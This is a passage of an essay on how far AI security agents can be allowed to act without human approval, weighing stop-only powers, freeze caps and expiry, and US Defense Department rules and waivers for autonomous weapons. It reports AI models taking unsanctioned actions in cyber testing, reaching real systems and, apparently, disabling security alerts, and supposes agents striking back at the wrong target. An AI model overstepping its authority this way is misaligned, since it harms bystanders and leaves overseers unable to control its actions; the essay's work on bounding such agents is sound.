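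Suppose an intruder steals $20,000 a minute from the payments company. If a person takes half an hour to stop the theft, the company loses $600,000. An agent that stops it in ten seconds limits the loss to about $3,000. With one such attack a year, the agent saves the company nearly $600,000 annually.

This is a strong case for speed, but most of the benefit comes from stopping the intruder. The agent could have a stop-only power, like a pause guardian in blockchain finance, to block a login or disconnect a server. Restoring service, changing code or striking back at the attacker's computers would still need people. The incidents in security tests support this limit, because they suggest that an agent allowed to strike back could attack the wrong company. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing, according to Axios.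 In Anthropic's four cases, the models reached real systems while their instructions described a simulation.

Letting an agent stop payments also carries risks. If each mistaken shutdown of all payments costs $50,000, 12 of them a year would cancel the agent's benefit. An agent that judges a million events a day makes 365 million judgements a year, so 12 mistaken shutdowns is one in about every 30 million judgements. An attacker might also stop the company's payments without breaking in, by making harmless activity look like an attack.

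A narrower stop is much easier to justify. If the agent can freeze only a single account and each mistaken freeze costs $50, the stop is still justified with up to 12,000 mistakes a year, or one in about 30,000. The freeze should end after a short time unless a person extends it. This limits the harm to an innocent customer, but someone has to review the freeze before it expires.

The company also has to limit how much the agents can shut down in total. A thousand copies of a defensive agent could all make the same mistake at once, as Facebook's DNS servers did in 2021. Capping the share of accounts or servers that the agents can freeze without a person's approval would keep part of the business running.

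The list should exclude logs, alarms and the emergency paths that people depend on. Turning off security alerts is also a way of stopping something, so an agent with a loosely worded stop-only power could do what OpenAI's agents did without exceeding its authority. The list should also exclude physical processes that are dangerous to interrupt. Cutting off the chlorine at a water treatment plant, for example, could be as harmful as adding too much. For an agent that regulates chlorine and pressure at such a plant, Kolhe suggests setting fixed limits within which it may act and referring anything outside them to a person.

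### Weapons and the waiver for urgent need

A wrong decision to start is far harder to accept when weapons are involved, because nobody can reverse a strike. The US Defense Department's main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

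The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review before formal development and another before the armed forces receive them. Three officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

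Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop the attack or get its operator's input before continuing, which is a military version of letting the agent fail. They also review testing, protection against tampering and whether the weapon would be lawful.

The emergency path is a waiver that the deputy secretary of defense can grant in cases of urgent military need. It covers the senior review but not the legal review, so one official can act in place of a quorum of three. Most human safeguards still apply to that decision, because the deputy secretary is identifiable and answerable to the secretary, the president and Congress. But the armed forces receive the weapon without three senior officials having agreed that its design and testing are adequate, and no later review can undo a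 strike on the wrong target.

A senior review is also usually less urgent than an overnight outage. It concerns a whole type of weapon, and urgent need in a war usually means days or weeks, so there is often time to gather three officials even if there isn't time for all the tests they would like. In that case, the reason for a waiver is probably that the evidence isn't ready, which is also a reason for caution.

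The directive allows advance permission for defence against attacks that leave only seconds to respond. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks don't need the senior review if they meet certain conditions. Eisenhower similarly gave advance authority for air defence, where the case for acting without the president was also strongest. An operator watches the supervised weapon and can stop it, although stopping it during an attack may also get people killed.

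The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, so an AI agent with tools for attacking computer networks falls outside this senior review. Other military rules may still apply to it.

A waiver would be safer if it named one weapon and one operation and ended on a fixed date. The three officials could continue their review while the weapon was in use, with the power to withdraw it. The armed forces would still get the weapon quickly, and a decision made under pressure would be less likely to become permanent.
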